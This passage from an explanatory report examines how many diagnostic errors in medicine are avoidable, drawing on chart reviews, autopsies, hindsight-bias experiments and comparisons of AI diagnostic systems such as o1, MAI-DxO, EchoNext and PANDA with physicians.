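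*Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) used the same definition in 21 English general practices. Pairs of general practitioners (GPs) reviewed 2,057 randomly chosen consultations and excluded cases with no evidence that anyone could have intervened. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for missed opportunities among 347 patients on Swiss internal medicine wards.

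A larger American study covered 29 academic medical centres but included only patients who had died or moved to intensive care, according to Axios' *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (2024). Schnipper, one of the researchers, warned in a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital that the study does not show how often errors occur in hospitals overall. HealthDay's *One in 14 Hospitalized Patients Face Harmful Diagnostic Errors* (2024) describes a review of 675 records that estimated the rate for general medical patients and counted only harmful errors. Marx and colleagues cite that review as evidence that most diagnostic errors are preventable.

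*Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors* (Fujimori, Ohta and Sano, 2023) used a much wider definition, counting an error whenever an emergency patient's diagnosis changed between admission and discharge or doctors never reached a diagnosis.

| Source | Patients | Error rate | Includes unavoidable errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | US outpatients | 5% of adults a year | No |
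| Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues | English GP patients | 4.3% of consultations | No |
| Marx and colleagues | Swiss medical inpatients | 15% | No |
| Axios | US patients who died or went to intensive care | 23% | Unclear |
| HealthDay | US general medical inpatients | 7%, harmful errors only | Unclear |
| Fujimori and colleagues | Japanese emergency patients, admitted or transferred | 13% | Yes |

The Japanese rate includes unavoidable errors, but also cases that many doctors would not call errors. A doctor may admit a patient with "suspected pneumonia" because more tests are needed. *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, a Swiss study, therefore calls changed diagnoses "discrepancies" and distinguishes them from errors. Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, give the example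 of a patient with a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C whose doctor diagnoses influenza. Two days later the temperature is 38.9°C and another doctor finds pneumonia on an X-ray. The first doctor may have missed a sign of pneumonia, or the pneumonia may have developed after the first visit.

National totals are no more certain. *Framing diagnostic error* (Hunter, Singareddy and Mundt, 2024) reports estimates of 40,000 to 4 million cases a year in the United States, and Singh's estimate of 12 million adults is above that range. An AHRQ report suggested that emergency departments alone may misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients, but *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out that the report extrapolated from four small studies outside the United States.

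### Autopsies

Autopsies come closer to counting all errors because a pathologist can find a disease whether or not anyone could have recognised it earlier. The Hospitalist's *An elderly woman with 'heart failure'* cites a large systematic review that put the rate of major errors between 8.4% and 24.4%. NEJM Clinician gives 10% to 15% for recent decades and notes that such figures don't show what caused the errors.

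Hunter and colleagues cite a teaching hospital where errors found at autopsy fell by 23% over 30 years. The hospital's researchers attributed the decrease to better technology, medical records and diagnostic tools. If they are right about the technology, some of the earlier errors were unavoidable with the science of the time.

Autopsies also have a selection problem. Graber (2013) observes in a review of the evidence that they have virtually disappeared in the United States and that only some deaths elsewhere lead to one. If doctors mostly request autopsies after puzzling deaths, the error rate among all deaths is lower than the rate among autopsied deaths.

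Subtracting avoidable errors from autopsy errors doesn't give a usable estimate of unavoidable error either. The American hospital study found errors in 23% of patients who had died or gone to intensive care. If all of those were avoidable, subtracting them from an autopsy rate of 8% to 24% would leave about 1% at most, and usually a negative number. The two rates aren't comparable because a chart review includes late diagnoses made while the patient was alive, whereas an autopsy finds only diseases that were still undiagnosed at death.

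### The case against calling them errors

Chart reviews depend on reviewers being able to tell a missed opportunity from bad luck. In *Diagnosing Diagnostic Mistakes* (2005), McNutt, Abrams and Hasler doubt that they can, and argue that medicine calls too many bad outcomes errors, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. They re-examined cases that an AHRQ website had published as preventable mistakes and often found no mistake. McNutt told Today's Hospitalist that his group had reached a different conclusion "virtually 100% of the time" (*The diagnosis wasn't right, but was it really a mistake?*, 2005).

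One of his examples is a man who became irritable and short of breath after surgery and died of a pulmonary embolism within hours. When McNutt's group described the case with its outcome, every doctor in the audience thought somebody had made a mistake. When the group withheld the outcome, the consensus diagnosis was alcohol withdrawal, and nobody mentioned an embolism.

If a panel of ordinary doctors would also have missed the diagnosis, the error was normal, but it may still have been avoidable. To show that it was unavoidable, we would have to compare the doctor with the best possible diagnostician, who might have considered an embolism in any patient short of breath after an operation.

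In another case, doctors treated a 62-year-old woman with crushing chest pain for a possible heart attack, but she died of an aortic dissection. The published commentary called this an error, partly because her chest X-ray showed a calcium deposit so small that the website had to magnify it for readers to see. McNutt and colleagues reply that nobody had shown that trained observers who didn't know the outcome would have seen the deposit and made the diagnosis.

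They also calculated the harm that testing more patients for dissection could do. They assumed that for every patient with a dissection, 250 have an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a sudden lack of blood to the heart. A perfect test would save the patient with the dissection. But if testing everyone delayed anticoagulant drugs for the other 250, and the delay caused a death or heart attack in 1% of them, it would harm 2.5 people for each life saved.

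The calculation is rough, and it counts a heart attack that the patient survives as equal to a death. It also assumes that doctors must test everyone or no one. If a sign identified a group with one dissection for every 50 coronary cases, testing that group would harm only one person for every two lives saved. The calculation is a good argument against testing every patient with chest pain, but it can't show that doctors had no acceptable way to find this woman's dissection.

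It does expose a weakness in chart reviews, though. Reviewers who start from a missed disease don't see the many patients with similar symptoms for whom the same decision was right. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, ignoring a positive test would miss 90 sick patients, while following it would create 45 false alarms. A reviewer who read only the files of those 90 patients would never learn about the false alarms.

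A 50-year-old radiologist read his own chest X-ray as consistent with pneumonia and later died of a heart attack, with fluid in his lungs. McNutt and colleagues go too far in denying that this was even a missed diagnosis. They argue that radiologists have no agreed criteria for telling pneumonia from heart failure on an X-ray, but by the outcome-based definition it was an error. Perhaps nobody could have avoided it from the X-ray alone, but an electrocardiogram or a troponin test might have shown a problem with his heart.

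Not everything a reviewer knows is a source of bias. McNutt told Today's Hospitalist that he had shown a CT scan to two radiologists. One, told that the patient had chronic abdominal pain, called the scan normal. The other, told that the patient had low potassium and might have an adrenal mass, found one 5.5 centimetres across. McNutt takes this as evidence that radiologists are suggestible. But the mass was visible and the low potassium was already known, so a radiologist given that information could have avoided calling the scan normal.

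### How much hindsight changes the verdict

Researchers can measure the effect in experiments by changing only the outcome of a case. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues gave 191 Dutch doctors four written cases and randomly assigned each case a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome. For three of the cases, the table shows the share of doctors who rated the care as adequate.

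| Case (quality of care, set in advance) | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, in which a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. Knowing about a bad outcome also made it seem more predictable. Doctors who read that the patient with abdominal pain did badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 32% on average, compared with 15% among those who read no outcome.

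These results only partly support McNutt. In the abdominal pain case, 56% of the doctors who knew about the bad outcome criticised the care, compared with 16% of those who didn't know the outcome. In the chest pain case, the figures were 95% and 92%. Hindsight can therefore account for most of the criticism in the abdominal pain case, where the care was reasonable, but hardly any in the chest pain case, where it was poor. However, the doctors were rating care in general, not whether a wrong diagnosis was avoidable.

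An experiment with 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee GPs addresses that question more directly, because all six of its cases had ambiguous diagnoses. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* reports that they scored the same decisions 5.25 out of 10 when the patient did badly and 6.26 when the patient did well.

### How far reviewers agree

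Reviewers who know the outcome still disagree about whether anyone missed an opportunity. In the English study, at least one of the two GPs flagged 207 consultations when working alone, but both flagged only 35, or 17%. Their overall agreement was 79%, but this overstates how well they agreed on missed opportunities, because they agreed much more often that a consultation contained none. After discussing the flagged cases, they settled on 89 missed opportunities. Both rated the missed opportunity as likely or certain in only 32 of these, and in the other 57 at least one GP considered it merely possible.

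The two reviewers in the study by Marx and colleagues also disagreed often. They independently agreed on 18 errors and differed on 48 other patients. After discussions with senior doctors, the team counted 32 of those 48 cases as errors. (That makes 50, but the published total is 52.) The resulting error rate was 15%. It would have been 5% if the team had counted only the errors that both reviewers found, and 19% if it had counted every disputed case.

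In one of their cases, a patient arrived with a fever and a red, swollen leg with bleeding blisters, and the doctors diagnosed a skin infection. They also suspected a clot in the lungs but could not do the usual CT scan because the patient was allergic to iodine. When the patient got worse overnight, they blamed the possible clot. The real cause was necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys deep tissue, and the patient needed emergency surgery the next morning. The reviewers concluded, perhaps rightly, that the doctors had misread the leg and given too much weight to the clot, but they already knew what the surgeons had found.

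Zwaan and Singh recommend that reviewers rate on a scale how confident they are that an error occurred, instead of answering yes or no. The ratings would show how many cases are doubtful, but they would not remove hindsight bias, which can make a reviewer confident in a wrong judgment.

### Patients without a diagnosis

Some patients never receive an explanation for their symptoms. Harish, Morgado and Stern cite a 1989 study which estimated that in up to 90% of outpatient visits, US doctors could not find a diagnosis that explained the patient's symptoms. That is an old upper estimate, and it doesn't measure the share of errors that are unavoidable, because many symptoms go away before anyone finds the cause, and a doctor may reasonably decide not to look for it.

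Having no diagnosis yet is also different from having a wrong one. An emergency doctor may rule out the dangerous causes of chest pain and send the patient home with "chest pain" as the only diagnosis. That label explains little, but it isn't false, and the next doctor can keep looking for the cause. A wrong diagnosis may lead doctors to stop looking and give the wrong treatment.

Zwaan and Singh describe a 48-year-old woman with abdominal pain whose doctor considered a blocked bowel but thought constipation was possible. She and the doctor agreed that she would try a medicine first and come back if it failed, to spare her the radiation and cost of a CT scan. She came back the next day, and a scan showed a blocked bowel. Most of the experts who discussed the case would have called this a delayed diagnosis if a blockage had been likely at the first visit, but waiting could have been good practice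 if it had been very unlikely.

The same information about patients can produce very different error rates, depending on how a study treats undecided cases. With two tests, the best rule for the 1,000 patients in the earlier example makes about 21 errors, 18 of them among patients with one positive and one negative result. If the doctor instead tells all of the roughly 104 patients with mixed results that the diagnosis is still open, the number of wrong diagnoses falls to about 3. A study that counted "no diagnosis" as an error would report about 107 errors.

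Fujimori and colleagues' study mixes the two in this way. "No diagnosis" was the most common final diagnosis among their 121 errors, at 23%. Without those patients, the error rate would have been about 10% instead of 13%.

Patients who remain undiagnosed after extensive testing are better evidence of a limit. Special programmes for undiagnosed diseases accept some of them, and each diagnosis a programme makes shows that more expertise or a further test could settle the case. The patients it can't diagnose may have a disease not yet known to medicine. But these patients are highly selected, so a programme's success rate is weak evidence about errors in an ordinary clinic.

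### The range that the evidence allows

There is no sound single figure for the share of diagnostic errors that are unavoidable. The best-known figure is 7%, the share of cases with only no-fault causes, but it comes from an unrepresentative sample and leaves out errors that had both no-fault and other causes. Studies of missed opportunities can't provide a better figure, because they define error in a way that makes the unavoidable share zero.

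The disputed cases in the two studies suggest how large the unavoidable share might be. At least one reviewer rated 57 (64%) of the 89 missed opportunities in the English study as only "possible". In the Swiss study, the two reviewers had not independently agreed on 34 of the 52 errors (65%). These figures don't measure the unavoidable share, because a disputed error may well have been avoidable. They don't set an upper limit on it either, because both studies had already excluded errors that seemed impossible to prevent. On this evidence, the unavoidable share could be anywhere from less than a tenth to well over half.

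The share of errors that are unavoidable also depends on what information the diagnostician could have obtained. In 31 of the 52 Swiss patients with an error, doctors had failed to order a necessary test or ordered it late. Some of these errors may have been avoidable only with further tests that would have been acceptable to run. The unavoidable share is therefore larger for a doctor or program that can only interpret an existing record than for one that can ask for more information.

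A better estimate would require experts to read each record as it stood when the doctor made the decision, without knowing the outcome. The records would have to include both patients whose disease was missed and similar patients who were diagnosed correctly, so that the estimate also accounted for the experts' false alarms.

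## How close do AI systems come to the limit?

Comparing AI systems with doctors is another way to look for avoidable errors. If a program diagnoses more patients correctly than doctors who read the same notes, some of the doctors' errors were avoidable. But the program may make avoidable errors too, so the limit of accuracy is at least as high as the program's score and may be higher.

### Emergency patients at three stages

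*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared two senior hospital physicians with o1, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2024. All three read the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the researchers chose the patients at random from those admitted to a general ward or intensive care over two weeks.

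The model and the physicians diagnosed each patient at three stages. At triage, when a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs a doctor, they had the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, and the nurse's note and first guess at the diagnosis. The second-stage notes contained the emergency physician's findings and reasoning, laboratory results and imaging reports. The third-stage notes came from the ward or intensive care unit that admitted the patient.

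Each answer was a ranked list of up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians had read the patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, to establish the final diagnosis. They scored each list on the Bond scale, where 5 means the list contains the exact diagnosis, 4 means it contains a very close one, and 0 means it contains nothing close. Scores of 4 and 5 counted as correct.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
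|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead shrank from 12 and 17 percentage points at triage to 3 and 12 at admission, and was statistically significant only at the first two stages.

These figures depend on the judgement of two raters, who independently gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. The difference between a 3 and a 4 decides whether an answer counts as correct. But the disagreement probably didn't favour o1, because the researchers had put all the lists into the same format. When asked whether a person or a program had written a list, one rater answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

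### Better reading and more information

The results give a rough breakdown of the physicians' errors at triage. Physician 2 missed 38 of the 76 diagnoses and o1 missed 25, so a better reading of the same notes could have prevented at least 13 errors. At hospital admission, o1 missed only 14, so information gathered after triage removed another 11.

| Errors at triage | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
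|---|---|---|
| Avoidable with the same notes | 9 | 13 |
| Removed by later information | 11 | 11 |
| Still present in o1's answers at admission | 14 | 14 |
| Total | 34 | 38 |

The first row is a minimum, since a better diagnostician than o1 might have got more out of the triage notes and also prevented some of the errors in the other two rows. The rows show what o1 could do with each set of notes, so the true share of avoidable errors may be larger.

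These differences are also between totals, so the model may have missed some patients whom a physician diagnosed correctly. In a separate test on 70 published cases, o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored higher than the older GPT-4 on 17 cases and lower on five. Someone who picked the better answer each time would have beaten both models, but would have needed to know the right diagnosis already. One correct diagnosis also reveals little about the limit. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an emergency patient whom the model correctly diagnosed with lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body. The notes may have pointed clearly to lupus, or lupus may have been only slightly more likely than another diagnosis.

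The later notes included the treating doctors' reasoning and, at admission, their assessment and plan, as well as new facts about the patient. A reader could do well by repeating a diagnosis that the treating team had already made, which may be partly why the physicians caught up with o1. The total of 11 errors in the second row therefore reflects other doctors' thinking as well as further examinations and tests.

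*Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* tested the model Claude 3 Opus on 104 difficult teaching cases. Given the patient's account and a physical examination, the model named the correct main diagnosis in 42.2% of cases. Adding basic laboratory and imaging results raised this to 54.5%. The two stages differed mainly in the findings the model received, so the extra 12 points came from information it had previously lacked.

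Two features of the emergency study make its figures hard to compare with the Bayes error. The first is its use of lists of five diagnoses. Suppose a patient's five most likely diagnoses have probabilities of 30%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The best single answer is right 30% of the time, but the best list of five includes the correct diagnosis 80% of the time. Similarly, on 143 published cases, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list 78.3% of the time but ranked it first only 52% of the time.

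Everyone also worked only from text. The doctors who treated these patients could see how ill they looked and hear how they breathed. Brodeur and colleagues stress that doctors routinely use such information and that their study did not test it. The avoidable errors in the first row of the table were therefore made by people reading notes, and a doctor at the bedside may have made fewer.

The sample was also small, at 76 patients, so chance could have affected the results. Based on its result at triage, o1's true accuracy among similar patients could be from about 56% to 77%.

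### Microsoft's simulated consultations

Most medical AI systems receive all of a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) instead has to decide what to ask and which tests to order.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The journal publishes these cases to teach doctors how to reason about difficult cases. A human or AI diagnostician starts with two or three sentences about the patient, for example that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and that antimicrobial drugs have not helped. The diagnostician can then ask questions, order tests or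 commit to a final diagnosis.

A separate language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full published case, including the diagnosis. It reveals findings only in response to specific requests and does not interpret results. If a finding would prove the diagnosis, the Gatekeeper reveals it only when the diagnostician orders the exact test that shows it.

Diagnosticians often asked for tests that the published case did not mention. The Gatekeeper originally replied "Not Available", which hinted that the real doctors had solved the case in another way. Nori and colleagues therefore changed it so that it invents a realistic result consistent with the rest of the case, without revealing that it has done so. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses and flagged eight as possible problems, but decided that none had given away the diagnosis.

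Invented results may make the simulation easier than real medicine. Real tests sometimes come back positive for a disease the patient doesn't have. If a patient has seven such tests, each with a specificity of 95% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false positive is about 30%. A Gatekeeper that has access to the diagnosis and is meant to give consistent results may produce fewer misleading results than real tests do. The limit of accuracy would then be higher in the simulation than for the same patients in a hospital.

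Another language model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, and a 4 means that any missing detail would not change treatment much. Physicians checked 112 of these grades and disagreed with five verdicts. They thought the grading model had been too strict in four of the five.

MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks up to three tests that would best distinguish them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests of little value, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

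In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected a harmful reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests at a total cost of $3,431, and gave the wrong diagnosis. MAI-DxO, which also used o3, asked whether the patient had swallowed any sanitiser. The patient admitted it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795. o3 alone may not have been able to reach the right diagnosis from the findings it had collected, but its error was avoidable with acceptable tests, because asking about sanitiser was free and would have prevented it.

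### Why the doctors' score changed

In the 2025 preprint, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80% to 86% of cases, depending on how much it could spend on tests, while 21 generalist doctors averaged 19.9%. In the version *Science* published in October 2026, MAI-DxO scored 83%, while doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

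Access to references thus accounts for nearly all of the difference between 20% and 36%. The doctors in the preprint could not use any, because the published cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. The other two percentage points could easily be due to differences between the groups of doctors.

References provide knowledge about diseases, not about the patient. The errors they prevented were therefore avoidable by the strict test, because a doctor who remembered everything in the textbooks would not have made them. Much of the remaining 47-point gap is probably avoidable too, but it combines two kinds of mistake, such as misreading a scan and never ordering it, because each diagnostician chose which findings to request.

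The gap does not measure how many errors hospitals could avoid. In the preprint, 17 of the 21 doctors worked in primary care and the other four were hospital generalists. The doctors spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. Outside the simulation, they could have referred many of these patients to a specialist or discussed them with colleagues. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) likewise cautions that the study did not include specialists working together. Nori and colleagues ask whether it would be fairer to compare such a system with a whole hospital team, since no single doctor can be expected to master every field.

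### Cases that have an answer

MAI-DxO's 17% error rate is weak evidence of how much diagnostic uncertainty is unavoidable. A teaching case normally ends with a diagnosis that convinced the doctors who published it, often because a particular test confirmed it, and a diagnostician in the simulation can order that test. The limit of accuracy on these cases must therefore be close to 100%, at least when there is no limit on spending. Most of the shortfall comes from the system's choice of tests, its interpretation of the results or the grading.

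For the same reason, a high score doesn't measure how well a system would do with patients whose illness nobody ever explains. Suppose doctors eventually diagnose 70 of 100 patients with puzzling symptoms and never diagnose the other 30. A journal can use only the 70 as teaching cases. A system that correctly diagnoses 83% of those will be right for 58 of the 100 patients. It might also be right about some of the other 30, but nobody could confirm it, so the published score would be 83% either way.

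Selection also affects how a case reads. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), which presents a test based on real emergency visits for chest pain, notes that published cases are written after the diagnosis is known and chosen for their value to teachers or journals. A writer who knows that a patient had a rare infection is more likely to mention a trip abroad and to leave out an irrelevant rash. Nori and colleagues argue that the Gatekeeper removes such hints by revealing findings only on request. This reduces the hints given by the order of the findings, but the Gatekeeper still relies on a text written by people who knew the diagnosis.

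The 304 cases include no healthy patients and none with harmless complaints, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a program that called everyone sick would be wrong about all 900 healthy patients, but it would get a perfect score on a test set that contained only the 100 sick ones.

The *Science* version adds a set of more typical emergency cases, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. These results make it less likely that the system's advantage is confined to rare diseases. But each of these cases also has an expected diagnosis to score answers against. Brodeur and colleagues' sample was random, so it wasn't selected for interesting cases, but it leaves out everyone the emergency department sent home, including patients whose pain went away before anyone found the cause.

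A model may also have memorised the diagnoses of published cases during training. This gives it information the doctors did not have, so its score can exceed the limit for the findings in the case. The evidence suggests that memorisation had little effect on these results. MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which were published after its training data ended, as on the others. The accuracy of o1-preview was 79.8% on cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% on later ones. The difference could be due to chance, but it could also reflect some memorisation. The Boston emergency records were not public, so memorisation is unlikely to have affected those results.

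### Learning from wrong diagnoses

Some AI systems learn to diagnose from hospital records, which contain misdiagnoses that nobody corrected. When a patient recovers despite a wrong diagnosis, doctors have no reason to change the record. Such errors can keep the system's accuracy below the limit set by the patients' findings.

Random errors do not necessarily have this effect. Suppose that 100 patients have the same findings, that 95 of them have disease A and five have disease B, and that doctors record the wrong disease for a random fifth of each group. The records then show A for 77 patients and B for 23. A program that learns to give the more common answer will give A for all 100 patients and be correct for 95 of them, although the doctors it learned from were correct for only 80.

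Errors that mostly go in one direction are more harmful. Now suppose that 60 of the 100 patients have A and 40 have B, and doctors mistake half of the A cases for B but never make the opposite mistake. The records show A for 30 patients and B for 70. The program learns to predict B and is correct for 40 patients, whereas the best possible rule would be correct for 60. More records of the same kind would only increase the program's confidence in the wrong answer.

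In general, let p be the true share of patients with A, and f the share of those patients whom doctors record as having B. The records show A for a share of p(1 − f), so when A is the likelier disease, the program learns the wrong answer if:

f > 1 − 1/(2p)

When 60% of patients have disease A and the rest have B, doctors who label every B patient correctly but mislabel more than 17% of the A patients as B will make B the more common label. When 90% have A, they would have to mislabel more than 44% of the A patients. Uncorrected errors are therefore most damaging where two diseases are hard to tell apart, which is also where doctors are most likely to make them.

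Testing the program on the same hospital's records would hide the problem. In the example with 60 and 40 patients, the program that always diagnoses B matches 70% of the records. A program that always diagnoses A would match only 30%, even though it would be right about 20 more patients.

Unlike the limit set by the Bayes error, this ceiling can rise without new information about the patient. The hospital could raise it by training the program on diagnoses confirmed by biopsy or long follow-up. General language models such as o1 also learn from textbooks and research papers, which probably makes them less dependent on any one hospital's mistakes.

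Mislabelled records can also distort the scores of general models. In the Boston study, the final diagnosis came from the patient's record. If the hospital was wrong and nobody noticed, a correct answer from o1 counted as an error, and an answer that repeated the hospital's mistake counted as correct. o1 is most likely to have repeated a mistake at admission, when the notes already contained the treating doctors' assessment. A model's score sets a minimum for the limit, but that minimum is only as reliable as the diagnoses used to score the model.

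### Results from newer models

By December 2026, both o1 and o3 are old models. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 simulated clinical tasks. GPT-4o, which Brodeur and colleagues had also included in their emergency study, gave the correct diagnosis in 66.4% of the tasks, GPT-5.1 in 73.9% and GPT-6 Astra in 87.4%. Because the tasks were the same for every model, GPT-4o must have made errors that GPT-6 Astra avoided in at least 21 of every 100 tasks.

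The most recent gains are small. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 86.2%, completing only about four fewer tasks correctly than GPT-6 Astra. These similar scores suggest a limit just above 87% but don't prove it, because models from the same company may share weaknesses and some of the reference answers may be wrong. The forecasts of university completion had the same problem, since similar results from several methods suggested a limit without proving one.

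A model can also reach the correct diagnosis without doing everything a case requires. GPT-6 Astra's score on *KlinikeBench* fell to 24.3% when a task counted as solved only if the model had also asked every required question and taken every required action. It asked 88% of the required questions but met the standard for actions in only 39% of tasks. In many of the cases it diagnosed correctly, it had evidently left out something the benchmark's designers considered necessary, such as a confirmatory test.

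In *Jev in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Sol chose the right diagnosis in 82.4% of 34 multiple-choice case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while on average 31.2% of readers' votes went to the correct option. The options rule out every disease that isn't listed, so the limit on accuracy is higher for these questions than for a doctor who has to think of the diagnosis unaided. With only 34 cases, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 67% to 92%.

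Models can fall short of the limit by being inconsistent. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), which uses tasks from real clinical records, the best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded on all three attempts at fewer than one in three tasks. Many of these tasks involve planning treatment, so the result does not measure diagnostic accuracy alone. But the same inconsistency in diagnosis would cause avoidable errors. If two diseases have probabilities of 70% and 30%, a program that names them at those rates is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always names the more likely disease is right 70% of the time.

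Running a system several times and combining the answers can reduce such errors. MAI-DxO's accuracy rose from 81.9% to 85.5% when several panels worked on each case and another panel chose the final diagnosis. But some of this improvement may have come from extra information, since the panels together ordered more tests, which raised the average cost from $4,735 to $7,184.

Most of these benchmarks count every missed diagnosis equally. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* compares earlier diagnostic benchmarks and finds that none separately reports missed diseases that need urgent treatment. Brodeur and colleagues did examine diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, using 18 teaching cases. The typical list from o1-preview included 92% of them, not significantly more than the doctors' lists did. A model can therefore move closer to the limit of accuracy without identifying more of the diseases that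 are most dangerous to miss.

The limit of accuracy is at least as high as the best score anyone has reached with the same information about the same kind of patients, allowing for chance and errors in the reference standard. For a list of five diagnoses based on the Boston triage notes, the limit is therefore at least about 67%. Setting an upper bound on the limit would require other evidence, such as a comparison of patients with identical records.

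## Can new tests and new kinds of data raise the limit?

In the Boston emergency study, o1 avoided some of the physicians' errors by reading the same triage notes better, and later examinations and tests removed others. AI can bring accuracy closer to the limit by extracting more from the data doctors already have, or raise the limit by using data that nobody used before.

Some useful data never reach the person making the diagnosis. *Integrative diagnostics* (Beauchamp, Bryan and colleagues, 2023) describes how radiologists and pathologists interpret their own tests without easy access to each other's results. In one US Veterans Affairs setting, 30% of clinicians reported that a missed test result had delayed at least one patient's diagnosis or treatment in the previous two weeks. Passing on such results raises the limit on accuracy for whoever makes the diagnosis, even though the hospital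 already had them.

### Heart disease in an ordinary electrocardiogram

Doctors use the electrocardiogram (ECG) mainly to find abnormal rhythms, blocked arteries and past heart attacks. They order an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, to find faulty valves or weak heart muscle. The cardiologist Pierre Elias says medical schools taught that an ECG cannot reveal such structural disease. He led the development of EchoNext, a program that tries to detect structural disease from the ECG.

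EchoNext learned from 1.2 million ECGs paired with echocardiograms from 230,000 patients. The echocardiogram supplied the right answer, and the program learned which ECG patterns went with it. NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital system where Elias works, reports that EchoNext scored 77% in a comparison with 13 cardiologists on 3,200 ECG readings. The cardiologists scored 64% on their own and 69% with the program's help.

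This is an improvement of the first kind. The ECGs already contained the information, so the limit of accuracy for an ECG was always higher than cardiologists believed. Some of their errors were avoidable by the strict test, even though perhaps no cardiologist could have avoided them. However, EchoNext selects patients for an echocardiogram rather than making the final diagnosis, and the echocardiogram raises the limit for those patients.

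The developers also ran EchoNext for eight months on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without telling their doctors the results. It rated 9% of them, more than 7,500 people, as high-risk. Over the following year, 55% of this high-risk group had an echocardiogram for other reasons. Nearly three-quarters of those scanned had structural heart disease, twice the usual rate for a first scan. NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that scanning the rest might have found about 2,000 more cases. This may be an overestimate, because it assumes that patients whose doctors saw no need for a scan were as likely to have the disease as those who were scanned.

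The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared the program, according to Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*. Otabor and colleagues tested a smaller version, EchoNext-Mini, on 45,878 patients from another hospital's records. Isleyen and Bulut (2026), in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*, point out that doctors had already referred all these patients for an echocardiogram, so the results may not hold for general screening. Some of the echocardiograms also took place months after the ECG. If one of these shows disease that the program didn't flag, the heart may have been healthy at the time of the ECG, in which case the program failed to predict later disease rather than making a diagnostic error.

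### Tumours on scans made for another reason

Only about 10% of people with pancreatic cancer survive for five years, largely because symptoms often appear late. A CT scan with an injected contrast dye can show the tumour, but many experts don't recommend it for screening because they think it involves too much radiation. Scans without dye are common and use less radiation, but radiologists have trouble seeing tumours on them.

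Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained a program called PANDA to find these tumours. According to Wang's *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, a radiologist marked the tumours on the contrast scans of more than 2,000 patients, and software transferred the marks to the same patients' scans without dye. PANDA could then learn what a tumour looks like on an image where a person can barely see it.

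*Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* reports that the deep learning model PANDA detected pancreatic lesions with a sensitivity of 92.9% and a specificity of 99.9% in a test on 20,530 consecutive patients. In a comparison reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), AI found 84% of pancreatic cancers on scans without dye, while radiologists found 53%. The gap was more than 44 percentage points for tumours smaller than 2 centimetres.

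PANDA also works in the first way, since it analyses scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. It can detect signs that people cannot see, but part of its advantage comes from finding tumours that an ordinary expert could have found without AI. The surgeon Diane Simeone told Wang that some of the tumours in the published study should have been "super obvious" to a well-trained radiologist.

### Forecasts from health records and sleep

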